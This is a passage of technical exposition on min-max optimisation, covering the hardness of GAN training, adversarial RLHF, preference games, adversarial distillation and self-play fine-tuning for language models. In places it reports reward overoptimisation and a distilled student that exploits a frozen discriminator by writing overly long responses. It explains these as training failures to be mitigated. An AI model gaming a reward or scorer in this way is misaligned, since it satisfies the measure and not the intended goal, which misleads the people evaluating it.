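Minimisation is easier than a min-max problem because every sufficiently small gradient step lowers the objective. If the objective is bounded below, it cannot keep falling by a fixed amount, so the method must eventually reach a nearly flat point. In a min-max problem, the generator lowers V while the discriminator raises it, so no single quantity has to fall, and the parameters of the two networks can return to where they started.

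The 2020 proof applies only to problems whose constraints tie the players' choices together, so that the generator's options depend on the discriminator's choice. In adversarial training, neither network's allowed weights depend on the other's. Whether the problem is also hard in that case remained open for more than five years. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) came closer to an answer by proving hardness for equilibria in which opposing players must use the same strategies.

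*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, February 2026) settled the question by proving that finding an approximate stationary point is PPAD-hard even when each player independently chooses a list of numbers between 0 and 1. This had been difficult to prove because hardness proofs for other games make one player copy the other, and in a zero-sum game the copied player then has an incentive to move away. The paper's construction allows the copying to fail, but sets the payoff so that every approximate stationary point still gives a solution to one of two problems already known to be hard.

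That result assumes that PPAD problems have no fast solution. Three months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026), removed the assumption for methods that use only the values of V and its gradient at chosen points, as gradient training does. Each evaluation counts as one query, and d is the number of variables per player.

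| Payoff | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Convex-concave | Approximate saddle point | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |
| One player only, not convex | Approximate stationary point | About 1/ε² |
| Concave in the discriminator's choice only | Approximate local solution | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Neither convex nor concave | Approximate stationary point | Exponential in d or 1/ε |

The problem remains hard even when the payoff has a simple formula. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, proved PPAD-hardness for payoffs made only of products of two variables, single variables and constants, with each variable in at most three terms. Such a payoff is linear in each variable separately but not necessarily in a player's whole list of choices, because one player may control both variables in a product, like the forgetful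 policy whose cost was xy. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reached a similar result for quadratic payoffs and proved that games between two teams of two are PPAD-complete.

The newest result concerns the smallest case, in which each player chooses one number. In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026, *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*) proved that every deterministic method needs at least on the order of 1/√ε queries. They also proved that the problem is at least as hard as any problem in CLS, a class that includes finding a stationary point of an ordinary function. For ε = 10⁻⁸ the query bound is about 10,000 times a constant, which a computer can easily manage, so with one number per player the difficulty is in reaching very high accuracy. For networks, the exponential bound in d matters much more.

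These theorems concern worst-case payoffs, and they do not show that a typical GAN has one. They do rule out a gradient method that works for all smooth games, so any convergence guarantee has to rely on some special structure, as those of Flokas et al. and Cai et al. do. The PPAD results also assume that the required accuracy rises with the size of the problem. For team games, it is still unknown whether a fixed accuracy such as 1% is easy to reach.

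### Training against past opponents

Some methods approach a mixed equilibrium, rather than a single pair of networks, by also training networks against earlier versions of their opponents. *An Online Learning Approach to Generative Adversarial Networks* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2017) derives one such method, Chekhov GAN, from the regret argument.

Their theorem covers a discriminator with a single layer, which gives an output x the score $1/(1+e^{-v\cdot x})$, where v is a list of weights. The generator can be any network, and when it is fixed, the 2014 objective is concave in v. In each round, the generator minimises its total payoff against all past discriminators, and the discriminator updates with a quadratic penalty. After T rounds, a random choice among all past generators and a random choice among all past discriminators form a pair whose duality gap is at most a constant divided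 by √T.

The generator in this scheme plays whatever would have worked best so far. This strategy failed badly in the example with losses of −x and x, but it works here because the penalty keeps each new discriminator close to the last, so the generator never faces a sudden reversal. However, the theorem also assumes that the generator can find a global minimum over its weights in every round, and no known method guarantees that for deep networks.

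The practical version takes gradient steps and keeps only a few past networks. Grnarova and colleagues tested it on images that each combine three handwritten digits, giving 1,000 classes, and counted how many classes the generator produced. On CIFAR-10, they searched for the generator's closest match to each photograph held out of training and measured how much the two differed.

| Past networks kept | Classes produced, out of 1,000 | Error on new photographs |
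|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GAN) | 629 | 59.5 |
| 5 | 743 | 56.7 |
| 10 | 795 | 53.8 |
| 25 | – | 46.8 |

The results also varied less between runs. For the digit classes, the standard deviation over ten runs fell from 121 with no past networks to 37 with ten past networks. A test on celebrity faces was less convincing. The number of test photographs that the generator seemed unable to cover fell from about 3,000 to 1,400 out of 50,000, but the standard deviations were larger than the difference.

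In all these experiments, the pictures came only from the newest generator. The theorem applies to a random choice among all past generators, so it does not explain the gains. A likelier explanation is that a generator trained to fool several past discriminators cannot succeed by moving all its outputs to wherever the latest one is weak.

The *double oracle* algorithm builds a mixture more selectively. MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023), a set of lecture slides, describes it as a method that people use in practice:

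1. Start with a short list of strategies for each player.
2. Solve the small game in which the players may use only the strategies on their lists. This gives mixed strategies p and q.
3. Find each player's best response among all strategies, $g'$ against q and $d'$ against p.
4. Stop if $V(p,d')-V(g',q)$ is at most ε. Otherwise add both responses to the lists and return to step 2.

The quantity in step 4 is the duality gap of p and q in the full game, so the algorithm can check whether it has succeeded. In rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of −1, 0 and 1, if both lists start with only rock, the best responses are paper and the duality gap is 2. With rock and paper on the lists, both players choose paper, the best responses are scissors, and the gap is still 2. Once all three are on the lists, both players mix them evenly and the gap is 0. A method can therefore be making progress before its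 duality gap falls.

In the game of naming the larger number, the algorithm never stops, because both players keep adding larger numbers. According to the MIT slides, a variant from 2023 always stops in games with two possible payoffs if they do not contain arbitrarily large copies of the larger-number game. Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren showed in 2016 that some of these games require an exponential number of best responses. For networks, each best response requires another training run, which is not guaranteed to find the best response.

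Hsieh and colleagues work directly with distributions over networks. According to Jin and colleagues, this approach uses proximal methods, which limit how far each update can move, and converges in the limit to a mixed equilibrium. As with Chekhov GAN, the guarantee does not cover a single network.

### What trained networks reach

The payoff during training is a poor measure of how close a pair is to a saddle point. In the game V = xy, with x and y between −1 and 1, the value is 0. The payoff at (1, 0) is also 0, but the discriminator could raise it to 1 by switching to y = 1. The duality gap in this game is |x| + |y|, which is 1 at (1, 0) and so shows that this pair is not a saddle point.

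One can estimate the duality gap of two trained networks by freezing the generator and training a new discriminator against it, then freezing the original discriminator and training a new generator against that. Apart from sampling error, the estimate is usually too low, because the new networks are unlikely to be perfect best responses. A large estimate shows that the original pair is not a saddle point, but a small one may only mean that the new networks trained badly.

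A large duality gap can also be unavoidable. In the previous section's game with a generator that cannot spread its outputs widely enough, every pair has a gap of at least 0.798. One therefore has to know how small the gap could be before blaming the training method for it.

Farnia and Ozdaglar in effect measured half of the duality gap in their six runs with frozen discriminators. The generator-discriminator pairs in those runs were not equilibria. The stationary points that Berard and colleagues examined in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* typically were not equilibria either.

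The example V = −x² + 5xy − y² shows how a point can be stable without being an equilibrium. When the discriminator learns faster than the generator, training settles at (0, 0). The point is stable only because the discriminator responds to the generator's moves. If the discriminator is frozen there, the generator can lower the payoff by moving either way, as in the freezing experiments. Trained GANs may be at such a point, but the freezing experiments alone cannot distinguish a local minimax point from a pair that had not finished training.

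This supports the view that adversarial training succeeds for reasons other than reaching a saddle point. A GAN user wants a generator that does well against any discriminator, which is the min-max problem. A saddle point also requires that no change to the generator would lower its loss against one particular discriminator, and this condition has no obvious use for making pictures.

The view has less support if it means that the game's solution does not matter. Keeping past discriminators, mixing several networks and letting the discriminator adjust before each comparison are all motivated by game theory, and all improved the results of GANs. But these changes also add computation or alter the gradients, and none of the experiments measured the full duality gap before and after. Optimistic mirror descent, which addresses cycling most directly, only matched other methods on image quality.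 There is better evidence that a generator benefits from strong and varied discriminators than that it benefits from being close to equilibrium.

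## Language models trained against discriminators and rewards

A language model chooses one token at a time, but a reward or a discriminator usually scores the whole response. We can treat the model as a policy π that, given a prompt x, assigns a probability π(y|x) to each complete response y. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,536 tokens, there are about $10^{7680}$ full-length responses. Because this number is finite, the distributions over responses form a convex, compact set. The expected score under a fixed scoring function is linear in π, and the usual penalties on π are convex. If the payoff is also concave in the discriminator's choice, Fan's theorem applies and the min-max and max-min values are equal.

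The convexity no longer holds because training changes only the model's weights. Suppose a model with one adjustable weight w answers yes or no to two prompts. It says yes to the first prompt with probability σ(w) and to the second with probability σ(2w), where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. A teacher says yes to each prompt 80% of the time. The discriminator gives "yes" a score between −1 and 1 on each prompt, and V is the teacher's expected score minus the model's, added over the two prompts.

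If the model moves first, its best choice is w = log 2. It then outputs yes 67% and 80% of the time, and V is about 0.133. If the discriminator moves first, V is 0. A model with a very large w almost always outputs yes to both prompts, and one with a very negative w almost never does. Using the first model 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time would match the teacher almost exactly, so against any fixed discriminator at least one of the two has a payoff of about 0 or less. The gap of 0.133 arises because the generator must be a single model instead of a mixture. Real models have billions of weights and can come much closer to a mixture, but the theorem does not guarantee that they reach it.

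### Choosing a policy against the worst plausible reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward function to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train a policy to earn a high reward. The reward function is unreliable for responses unlike those in the data. Training can therefore move the policy towards responses that the reward function scores too highly, a problem known as *overoptimisation*.

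Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, address it by letting an adversary choose the reward function r. In their notation the policy maximises. With the signs reversed, the policy minimises and the reward function maximises

$$V(\pi,r)=\eta\,\mathbb E\bigl[r(x,y_0)-r(x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\bigr]-L(r).$$

Here y is the policy's response and $y_0$ comes from a fixed baseline policy. The KL term penalises the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model before this stage of training, and η and β are positive weights. L(r) measures how badly r fits the comparisons. It is the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which follows from the Bradley-Terry model, where the probability that people prefer one response to another is σ of the difference in reward. The adversary therefore looks for a reward function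 under which the policy does poorly relative to the baseline, but L(r) penalises reward functions that contradict the data.

The policy we want solves the min-max problem. Solving it directly would require a new worst-case reward function for every policy we try. Exchanging the order removes this difficulty:

1. Replace $\min_\pi\max_r V$ with $\max_r\min_\pi V$.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy is $\pi_r(y|x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z_r(x)$, where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.
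3. Putting this policy into V leaves $\eta\,\mathbb E[r(x,y_0)-\beta\log Z_r(x)]-L(r)$, which the adversary maximises.
4. The formula in step 2 also expresses the reward in terms of the policy: $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$. The terms in $Z_r$ then cancel, including those in L, which only compares responses to the same prompt.
5. After a change of sign and the removal of a constant, the problem is to minimise

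$$\eta\beta\,\mathbb E[-\log\pi(y_0|x)]+L\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

No adversary or separate reward function remains. The first term is a supervised loss that trains the policy to imitate the baseline. The second is the loss of *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common method for training on comparisons. Liu and colleagues call the combination regularised preference optimisation (RPO). In their experiments, the baseline responses are the responses that people or models preferred in the data.

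Step 1 uses the minimax theorem, which needs conditions on the set of available reward functions. Liu and colleagues assume that this set is compact and that V satisfies Fan's version of concavity in r. This means that for any two reward functions and any weighting, some function in the set gives V at least the weighted average of their values against every policy. The concavity condition holds if the set is convex, because r enters V linearly apart from L, which is convex. For example, the set could contain all functions with values between 0 and R and a common limit on how steeply they change. If two reward functions count as close when they nearly agree on every response, this set is compact and V is continuous in r. The policy may be any distribution over responses that the reference model can produce.

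The KL penalty gives the best response in step 2 a closed formula and makes it unique. Because the best response is unique, the policy found from the worst reward also solves the min-max problem. The entropy term in Ho and Ermon's proof ensures uniqueness for the same purpose.

These conditions apply to an ideal set of reward functions. A network with weights θ, trained to minimise the final loss, can represent only rewards of the form $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This set is generally not convex and may be unbounded, so swapping min and max justifies the form of the loss but does not prove that the two orders give the same value for a particular network.

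### What the supervised term changes

A small example from Liu and colleagues has three possible responses, a, b and c, with true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which a beats b.

| Policy | a | b | c | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.675 |
| A possible DPO solution | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.5 |
| RPO solution | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

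DPO only needs to make the probability of b negligible relative to that of a, so it may give half the probability to c, which nobody has evaluated. The resulting model is worse than the reference model. The supervised term prevents this by rewarding a high probability for a.

The adversary in the original game has the same effect. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the baseline always produces a, and β = 1/2. The worst reward function for any policy scores a at 1 and the other two responses at 0. The policy's best response then produces c about 2.6% of the time. An ordinary fit to the comparison does not constrain the reward for c, which could equally be 1, and the policy would then produce c about 16% of the time.

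Liu and colleagues also bound how far the policy can fall short of any chosen competitor. The bound is proportional to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. It requires the true reward function to be in the available set and the data to cover the competitor's responses well, though the data need not cover every possible response. The guarantee can be very loose because the bound contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which is about 14 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5.

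The experiments started from two models with about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma. Both methods used the same settings apart from the added term. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are length-adjusted win rates against a version of GPT-4.

| Benchmark and base model | DPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, Mistral | 7.28 | 7.38 |
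| MT-Bench, Gemma | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Mistral | 21.2% | 23.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, Gemma | 15.4% | 15.5% |

In comparisons judged by GPT-4, RPO beat DPO 56% of the time for one base model and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 examples, which gives a standard error of about four percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split. RPO's clearest effect was to keep the probability of the preferred responses in the training data much higher than DPO did. Two earlier methods had added a similar supervised term, so the minimax argument mainly justifies a practice that people had already found useful.

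### Alignment games that need no exchange

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, also turn a training objective into a game, but they don't need to swap min and max. They consider models that write out their reasoning before giving an answer. Many different chains of reasoning lead to the same answer, and the objective depends on how often the model gives each answer:

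$$J(\pi)=R(\nu_\pi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\nu_\pi$ is the distribution of final answers, $\pi_0$ is the model before training and R is a convex function that can, for example, penalise a model for giving the same answer too often. Computing the gradient of R directly would require summing the probabilities of all chains of reasoning that lead to each answer.

Convex conjugates, which turned f-divergences into GAN payoffs, avoid this sum. They give

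$$R(\nu)=\max_u\Bigl[\sum_z\nu(z)u(z)-R^*(u)\Bigr],$$

where u assigns a number to each answer z. The expression in brackets is an average over the model's answers, so one can estimate it from samples. Mohri and colleagues write u as −β log q, where q is a distribution over answers that they call the target. The policy minimises and the target maximises.

For every policy, the maximum over u equals R, so the min-max problem is the original problem rewritten, and the order of min and max never changes. If a policy's payoff against its worst target is within ε of the min-max value, its original objective is within ε of the best possible. In a follow-up, *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026) note after the error bound that their "proof does not invoke the minimax theorem".

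The minimax theorem matters for finding the optimal target first and then the policy that best responds to it. The payoff is strictly convex in the policy and concave in u, so with finitely many responses the min-max and max-min values are equal. The payoff may not be concave in q, but replacing u by q only relabels the target's choices, so both values stay the same.

Even when min and max can be swapped, not every training scheme converges. Mohri and colleagues recommend alternating exact best responses, and argue that this always converges in strictly convex-concave games. But the theorem they cite is about minimisation, and in such games the method can fail to converge, even with one of the kinds of objective they use.

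Suppose there are two answers, and R is half the sum of their squared probabilities. The initial model gives the first answer 90% of the time. If the current policy gives the first answer with probability p, the target's best response leads to a new policy that gives it with odds of $9e^{-(2p-1)/\beta}$ to 1.

- With β = 1, the share of the first answer goes from 90% to 80.2%, then 83.1%, and settles at the optimum of 82.5%.
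- With β = 0.1, it goes from 90% to 0.3%, then to more than 99.99%, and keeps jumping between the extremes. The optimum is about 59%.

Smaller policy updates can prevent these jumps. Mohri and colleagues use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. They also describe methods that update both players gradually and average the results. These methods are guaranteed to converge when the payoff is convex-concave.

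They trained three language models with about 3 billion parameters without giving them correct answers. One method rewarded a response if its answer matched the majority across a question and a paraphrase of it. Another rewarded responses for agreeing with the others in the group. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by 3.2 to 9.2 percentage points. These gains show that agreement is a useful training signal, but they do not show whether the players reached an equilibrium, because the majority vote only roughly approximates the theory's target.

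The follow-up deals with an error in estimating the target's response. Some of these games use the logarithm of an answer's probability as the reward, but training estimates that probability from a small group of responses, often 16. On average, the estimated logarithm is lower than the true one, so rare answers receive an unintended penalty. By the paper's approximation, the error is about 0.03 for an answer with probability 50% and 0.28 for one with probability 10%, before scaling by β.

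For games whose reward is a polynomial in the probability, Mohri and colleagues give estimates without this bias. In the example with squared probabilities, the observed frequency is enough. For the logarithm, they prove that some bias is unavoidable. The best estimator's worst error, weighted by the answer's probability, shrinks with the square of the group size. This estimator's values can be computed before training and stored in a short table, so using it adds no computation during training.

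### Preference games between two policies

A reward function puts all responses on one scale, but people's preferences may not fit on one. Suppose one third of people rank three responses A, B, C, one third rank them B, C, A, and one third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, a cycle that no reward function can represent.

Instead of fitting a reward, one can let two policies compete. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed this approach for language models in 2023. Let V(π, π′) be the probability that people prefer a response from π′ to one from π, with ties counted as half. The policy π minimises V and its rival π′ maximises it. Exchanging the two policies turns every win into a loss, so

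$$V(\pi,\pi')+V(\pi',\pi)=1.$$

If both players choose from the same set of policies, the min-max and max-min values add up to 1, but symmetry alone does not determine either value. With the three responses above and no mixing, whoever commits first loses two thirds of the time, so the min-max value is 2/3 and the max-min value is 1/3. When mixing is allowed, the minimax theorem makes the two values equal, so both are 1/2. This guarantees a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy produces each response one third of the time.

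Von Neumann's finite theorem is enough here, because V is linear in each policy and the number of responses is finite. Sion's theorem enters when training also penalises distance from a reference model. The payoff becomes

$$V(\pi,\pi')+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

which is convex in π and concave in π′ but no longer linear. The symmetry remains, so the value is still 1/2. The penalties also make the equilibrium unique, and both players use the same policy in it.

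For networks of limited size, the max-min and min-max values still add up to 1 but may differ. The minimax gap is twice the amount by which the min-max value exceeds 1/2, so if no rival network of the same kind can beat a given policy more than 55% of the time, the gap is at most 0.1. As with a duality gap, failing to find a stronger rival is weaker evidence than proving that none exists.

### Distillation against a discriminator

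*Distillation* trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. If a company offers the teacher only as an online service, the student's developers may see its responses but not its token probabilities. They can train the student to reproduce those responses, but this training includes no feedback from the teacher on the student's own responses.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, introduced generative adversarial distillation, or GAD, to supply that feedback. The student is the generator, and a discriminator D gives each response a score. With the signs converted, the payoff is

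$$V(\pi,D)=\mathbb E\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $y_T$ is the teacher's response and y is the student's. The discriminator raises V by scoring the teacher's responses higher.

Over all distributions and scoring functions, this game meets the conditions of Fan's theorem, because V is linear in π and concave in D, and the set of distributions is compact. The game also has an explicit saddle point, where the student matches the teacher and the discriminator gives all responses the same score. If the student matches the teacher, no discriminator can raise V above −log 2, about −0.693. If all responses get the same score, V equals −log 2 for every student. Ye and colleagues call their method a minimax game, but they do not use a minimax theorem, and the method does not need one.

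In practice, the student maximises its average score D(x, y) instead of minimising V, so the two training objectives do not sum to zero. For a fixed discriminator, however, giving only the highest-scoring responses is optimal under both student objectives. The two games therefore have the same equilibria when the student can choose any distribution over responses, although their gradients differ.

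In the main experiments, the teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the training data were its responses to about 200,000 prompts. The discriminator started as a copy of the student with an added output for the score. Both models were first trained on the teacher's responses for one pass through the data, then against each other for two passes. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with reference answers that GPT-4o had written, and a score of 50 means parity. On the main test set, the teacher scored 51.7.

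| Student | Before | Supervised distillation | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also did better than supervised distillation on three other sets of prompts. In almost all the human comparisons, people preferred its responses more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time.

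These scores measure quality, not closeness to the teacher. The 14B student scored slightly higher than its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, which a perfect copy would not do. Its responses on the main test set averaged 439 tokens, against the teacher's 329, so it clearly had not matched the teacher's distribution. Ye and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report partly by its GPT-4o score, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

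The balance between the student and the discriminator affected the student's score. Without initial training for its discriminator, the 7B student's score fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below supervised distillation. Replacing the 3B student's 3B discriminator with a 7B one also lowered the score, from 48.9 to 47.8. In the min-max problem, a stronger discriminator measures the student's faults more accurately, but it can still produce worse training results if the student cannot learn from the discriminator's scores.

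### Why a frozen discriminator fails

Ye and colleagues also tested training the student and discriminator separately instead of jointly. They trained a student on the teacher's responses for one pass, froze it, and trained a discriminator against it for two passes. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward for training the student. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit the discriminator by writing very long responses, up to 1,300 tokens. With joint training, the student did not do this over thousands of steps.

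A result from Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, helps explain this. If the discriminator trains on responses from the teacher's distribution τ and a student's distribution q, its optimal score is

$$D^*(x,y)=\log\frac{\tau(y|x)}{q(y|x)}+c(x),$$

where c(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt. The score measures how much more often the teacher gives a response than that student does. It does not measure how often the teacher gives it overall.

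Suppose there are two kinds of response, A and B. The teacher $\tau$ gives A 80% of the time, and the student $q$ gives it 20% of the time. The optimal discriminator scores A higher than B by log 16, about 2.77. If we freeze these scores and train the student without a penalty, it will give only A. If we add a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from $q$, the best new policy is proportional to $q\,(\tau/q)^{1/\beta}$.

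| Weight β of the KL penalty | Share of A in the new policy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 1/2 | 98.5% |
| 0 | 100% |

At β = 1 the new policy matches the teacher exactly, so a frozen discriminator can be enough if it is optimal and the penalty has the right weight. GAD usually used a weight of 0.001, which is weak enough to make overshooting likely, although it is not directly comparable with the β in the table because GRPO also rescales the scores. Another possible cause is that the frozen discriminator scored the student's later responses wrongly, because it had been trained on few responses that long. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

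### Keeping past students in the discriminator's data

A discriminator that trains only on the latest student's responses may lose its ability to detect faults that the student has temporarily stopped making. Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of each discriminator batch from it. The student still learns only from scores for its current responses. This resembles training a GAN against past opponents, except that here the discriminator is trained against past generators.

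The pool changes the reward the discriminator learns. In the example with A and B, suppose that past students gave each response half the time. The student responses in the discriminator's data are then 35% A and 65% B, and the difference in score falls from 2.77 to 2.01, so the student receives a less extreme signal.

The pool can also make the reward lag behind the student. If the current student already matches the teacher at 80% A while the pool still contains 50% A, the optimal discriminator still scores A higher by about 0.77, which pushes the student past the teacher. This effect disappears once newer responses replace the old ones. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool lowers the average error of the learned reward if it reduces random variation by more than the bias this lag adds.

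They trained two student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on GPT-5-Chat responses and gave GAD and the new method the same amount of discriminator training. Three language models judged the results on four sets of prompts. The table shows the new method's average gain over GAD in percentage points.

| Judge | Qwen student | Llama student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.3 | 1.1 |
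| Gemma-3-27B | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The new method did better in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. Ma and colleagues note that the combinations share prompts and reference answers, so they are not independent tests.

They also measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's response above the current student's. In one run of 748 updates with ordinary GAD, its accuracy averaged 89% but fell below 50% six times. With the pool, its accuracy fell below 50% only once and varied less. A discriminator facing a perfect copy of the teacher would be right half the time, so an average of 89% means the student remained easy to recognise for most of training. This alone does not rule out an equilibrium, because a 7B student may be unable to match GPT-5-Chat.

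Ye and colleagues write the game with the student moving first, while Ma and colleagues write the same payoff with the discriminator moving first. The two problems have equal values when optimized over all distributions, but they may not for networks of fixed size. Neither paper relies on swapping the min and max, since both methods alternate updates to the student and the discriminator.

### Self-play as imitation

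Self-play fine-tuning, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, also trains a model to tell its own responses from better ones, but without a separate discriminator. In round t, the current model $\pi_t$ writes responses to prompts for which the training data contain good answers. The next model π minimises

$$\mathbb E\left[-\log\sigma\!\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_T|x)}{\pi_t(y_T|x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}\right)\right],$$

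where $y_T$ now comes from the data, y comes from $\pi_t$, and λ is a positive weight.

This is the discriminator's loss in GAD with the score $D=\lambda\log(\pi/\pi_t)$. The same formula makes π the best response to D under a KL penalty of weight λ, so one minimisation trains the discriminator and the policy together. In this sense self-play is a form of adversarial imitation learning. It uses the same substitution as DPO but does not swap min and max. Showing that the data distribution τ is a solution does not require the minimax theorem, because training leaves a model that already matches τ unchanged.

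If each round reaches its exact optimum, the result of Ma and colleagues gives the next model:

$$\pi_{t+1}\propto\pi_t\left(\frac{\tau}{\pi_t}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1, the model reproduces the data distribution after a single round. With larger values, it approaches the distribution gradually. In the example with a target of 80% A and a model that starts at 20%, λ = 2 gives 50%, then 67%, then 74%. With λ = 1/2, the model jumps to 98.5%, then back to 20%, and alternates between the two forever. For smaller λ, the jumps grow. Training for only a few gradient steps per round can prevent this overshooting, but convergence then depends on the training method and isn't guaranteed by the existence of the solution.

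### A critic that looks for one fault

Some tasks have too many requirements to check every one. A biography may contain dozens of facts, and a program may have to handle many unusual inputs. Reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic (RLAC, ICLR 2026) trains a second language model, the critic, to name a likely fault in each response. An external validator, such as a fact checker or a program test, then checks only for that fault. The generator receives a reward if the response passes, and the critic receives one if it fails.

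Let F(y, k) be 1 if response y fails check k and 0 if it passes. The critic chooses k after reading y, so its strategy is a rule k(y) that picks a check for each possible response. With a perfect validator, the payoff is

$$V(\pi,k)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[F(y,k(y))\bigr].$$

The critic's best rule against every generator is to name a fault whenever a response has one. A generator therefore gains nothing by seeing this rule in advance. The min-max and max-min values are both 0 if some response passes every check and both 1 otherwise, so no minimax theorem is needed to show that they are equal.

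The result changes if the critic must choose a check without seeing the response. Suppose there are two checks and every possible response fails exactly one of them. A critic that reads the response always finds the fault, but without reading it, the critic can do no better than pick a check at random with equal probability, which finds the fault half the time against any generator.

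## Games in which the order of play still matters

A critic that reads a response before choosing its check has an advantage that reordering min and max would not show. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, describes a three-player game in which it also matters what each side sees before it acts. Hugh, a human expert, performs a task such as writing an explanatory document. Arthur, an AI system, tries to pass for Hugh. Eva, another AI system, sees their outputs and tries to tell which is whose. Arthur is therefore the generator, Eva the discriminator and Hugh the source of the data.

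Hugh must always succeed at the task, but unlike the data in a GAN, he cooperates by choosing a way of succeeding that makes Eva mistake him for Arthur. A companion essay, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, explains why this helps. Suppose Hugh, the human player of a video game, sometimes collects a star, which Arthur cannot learn to do. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. If Arthur then trains to collect stars, it may score very few points, even if it could have scored as well as Hugh by other means. Hugh can prevent this by not collecting stars.

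The scheme can teach Arthur only what Hugh and Arthur can both do in ways that Eva cannot distinguish. Christiano calls this the "intersection" of their abilities, and it can be smaller than either one's abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way to move.

### The case for letting Eva commit first

Christiano wants Eva to settle on a model before Hugh chooses a demonstration. Hugh can then inspect that one model and work around it, instead of reasoning about every classifier Eva might learn. The argument that this order is harmless runs as follows:

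1. Eva gains exactly what Hugh and Arthur lose.
2. Hugh and Arthur want the same thing, so they form a team.
3. In a zero-sum game between two players or two teams, either side may move first "without changing the essential character of the game".
4. Eva is a clever enough learner to anticipate how Hugh will approach the task.
5. Eva can therefore commit before Hugh does.

Premise 1 holds in the version with explicit payoffs, where Eva gets 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, and Arthur gets the opposite. The premise still holds when Hugh is required to succeed, because the requirement only limits which strategies he may choose. His set of allowed strategies is also still convex, because choosing at random between two successful strategies still succeeds.

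To support premise 3, Christiano cites Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, in which either one classifier defeats all of Arthur's strategies or one mixture of strategies defeats all classifiers. This is minimax equality for two players, and extending it to two teams requires a further condition.

### Teams without a shared coin

*Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) studies a version of matching pennies with two players on one side. Each teammate and the opponent pick 0 or 1, and the team wins if both teammates' bits differ from the opponent's (the opponent's choices are relabelled here). The teammates may agree on a plan beforehand but cannot see each other's random draws.

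If the teammates commit first, the most they can guarantee is a 1/4 chance of winning, which they get by each picking 1 with probability 1/2. The arithmetic is the same as for the policy with no memory of its first action. If the opponent commits first, both teammates can play the bit it names less often and win at least half the time. If V is the probability that the team loses, the min-max value is 3/4 and the max-min value is 1/2.

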